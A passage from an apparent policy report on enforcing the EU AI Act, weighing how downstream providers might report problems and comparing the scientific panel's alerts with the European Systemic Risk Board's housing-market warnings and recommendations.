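However, downstream providers have less incentive to complain than suppliers who report late payment to get their money. A downstream provider that suspects a laboratory of neglecting cybersecurity gains little if the AI Office fixes the problem, and by complaining it risks losing its supplier's goodwill and facing awkward questions about its own product. The AI Office should therefore expect few complaints about Article 55, and should not take a lack of complaints as a sign that there are no problems.

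A survey like the British one could be an inexpensive remedy. Each year, more than 2,500 suppliers report their experiences with individual retailers, without having to accuse anyone. Retailers take an interest in their scores, and some told the government that wanting to improve them influences how they behave. The AI Office could similarly ask downstream providers whether each large model provider's documentation was accurate, whether anybody answered their questions, and whether the company had reported an incident. The answers would not prove an infringement, but the Office could use them to decide where to send its requests for information.

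### Warnings from the European Systemic Risk Board

The nearest counterpart to the panel's alerts is in finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) under Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system, which supervisors of individual banks might miss. Most voting members of its General Board are governors of national central banks. The others include the president of the European Central Bank, a member of the Commission and three members of the ESRB's scientific committee.

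The ESRB can issue a warning, which describes a significant risk, or a recommendation, which also sets out what the recipient should do and by when. It may address either to the EU as a whole, to member states or to financial supervisors, but it cannot give them orders. A warning needs a simple majority of the voting members present. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and so does a decision to publish either. An alert from the AI Act's panel is harder to adopt than a warning in one respect, because it needs a majority of all the panel's members, not just those present.

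Recommendations come with a duty known as "act or explain". The recipient must tell the ESRB and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, what it has done in response, and justify any failure to act. If the ESRB considers the justification inadequate, it informs the recipient and the Council. When the recommendation is public, the European Parliament may also invite the ESRB's chair to discuss the matter. There is no fine or further step. Recipients of a warning have no duty to reply.

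The ESRB has used both instruments on housing markets because it was concerned about rapidly rising prices and households with large mortgages. It published its findings in three rounds.

| Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 8: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, the UK | None |
| September 2019 | 5: Czechia, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | 6: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
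| February 2022 | 5: Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | 2: Austria, Germany |

All eight recommendations went to countries that had already received a warning. Seven of the eight countries warned in the first round later received a recommendation, so the ESRB still saw a problem there roughly three to five years after its warning. The warnings alone did not resolve these problems, but they may still have had some effect. Interest rates were very low for most of the period, and house prices might have risen even faster if governments had ignored the ESRB altogether.

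The ESRB's recommendations had varied results. Luxembourg passed a law in December 2019 that allowed its authorities to limit mortgages, and they capped loans relative to home values from January 2021. The bill was already before parliament when the recommendation came, so the ESRB deserves only part of the credit, although its 2016 warning may have helped to start the process. Austria introduced binding limits on new mortgages in August 2022, six months after the ESRB published its recommendation, and let them expire in mid-2025. The ESRB also wanted the Netherlands to lower its mortgage limit, which allows people to borrow the full value of a home, but the Dutch government left it unchanged.

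The ESRB could do nothing more about the Dutch decision, just as the panel can do nothing if the AI Office closes an alert. But the Dutch government had to give its reasons, so other governments, economists and members of parliament could judge whether helping first-time buyers get a home was worth the risk. The AI Office does not have to explain why it closed an alert, so the panel may not know whether to collect better evidence and try again.

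In other respects, an alert is stronger than an ESRB warning or recommendation. The AI Office has two weeks to decide on a complete alert, while governments often had years to respond to the ESRB's recommendations on housing. The Office can also act directly on the company concerned, whereas a government that the ESRB warns about mortgages may have to pass a law before any authority can restrict them.

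The ESRB also has advantages that no change in procedure would give the panel. Its members run the institutions that collect figures on lending and house prices, and a governor who votes for a warning has a large staff to check the analysis, whereas panel members may have to test a model in their spare time. The ESRB took between two and three months to publish each round after adopting it, but this did little harm because housing risks build up over years and show in regular statistics. A dangerous AI capability can appear with a single release, so a similar delay could do more harm.

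Publication is also easier for the ESRB because its housing warnings name countries rather than companies. A warning about Danish mortgages will not drive customers away from one particular bank, but a published alert could drive them away from a model provider. This is a reason for caution about publishing alerts as the ESRB publishes its warnings, but it does not justify withholding an explanation from the panel, whose members would have to keep it confidential.
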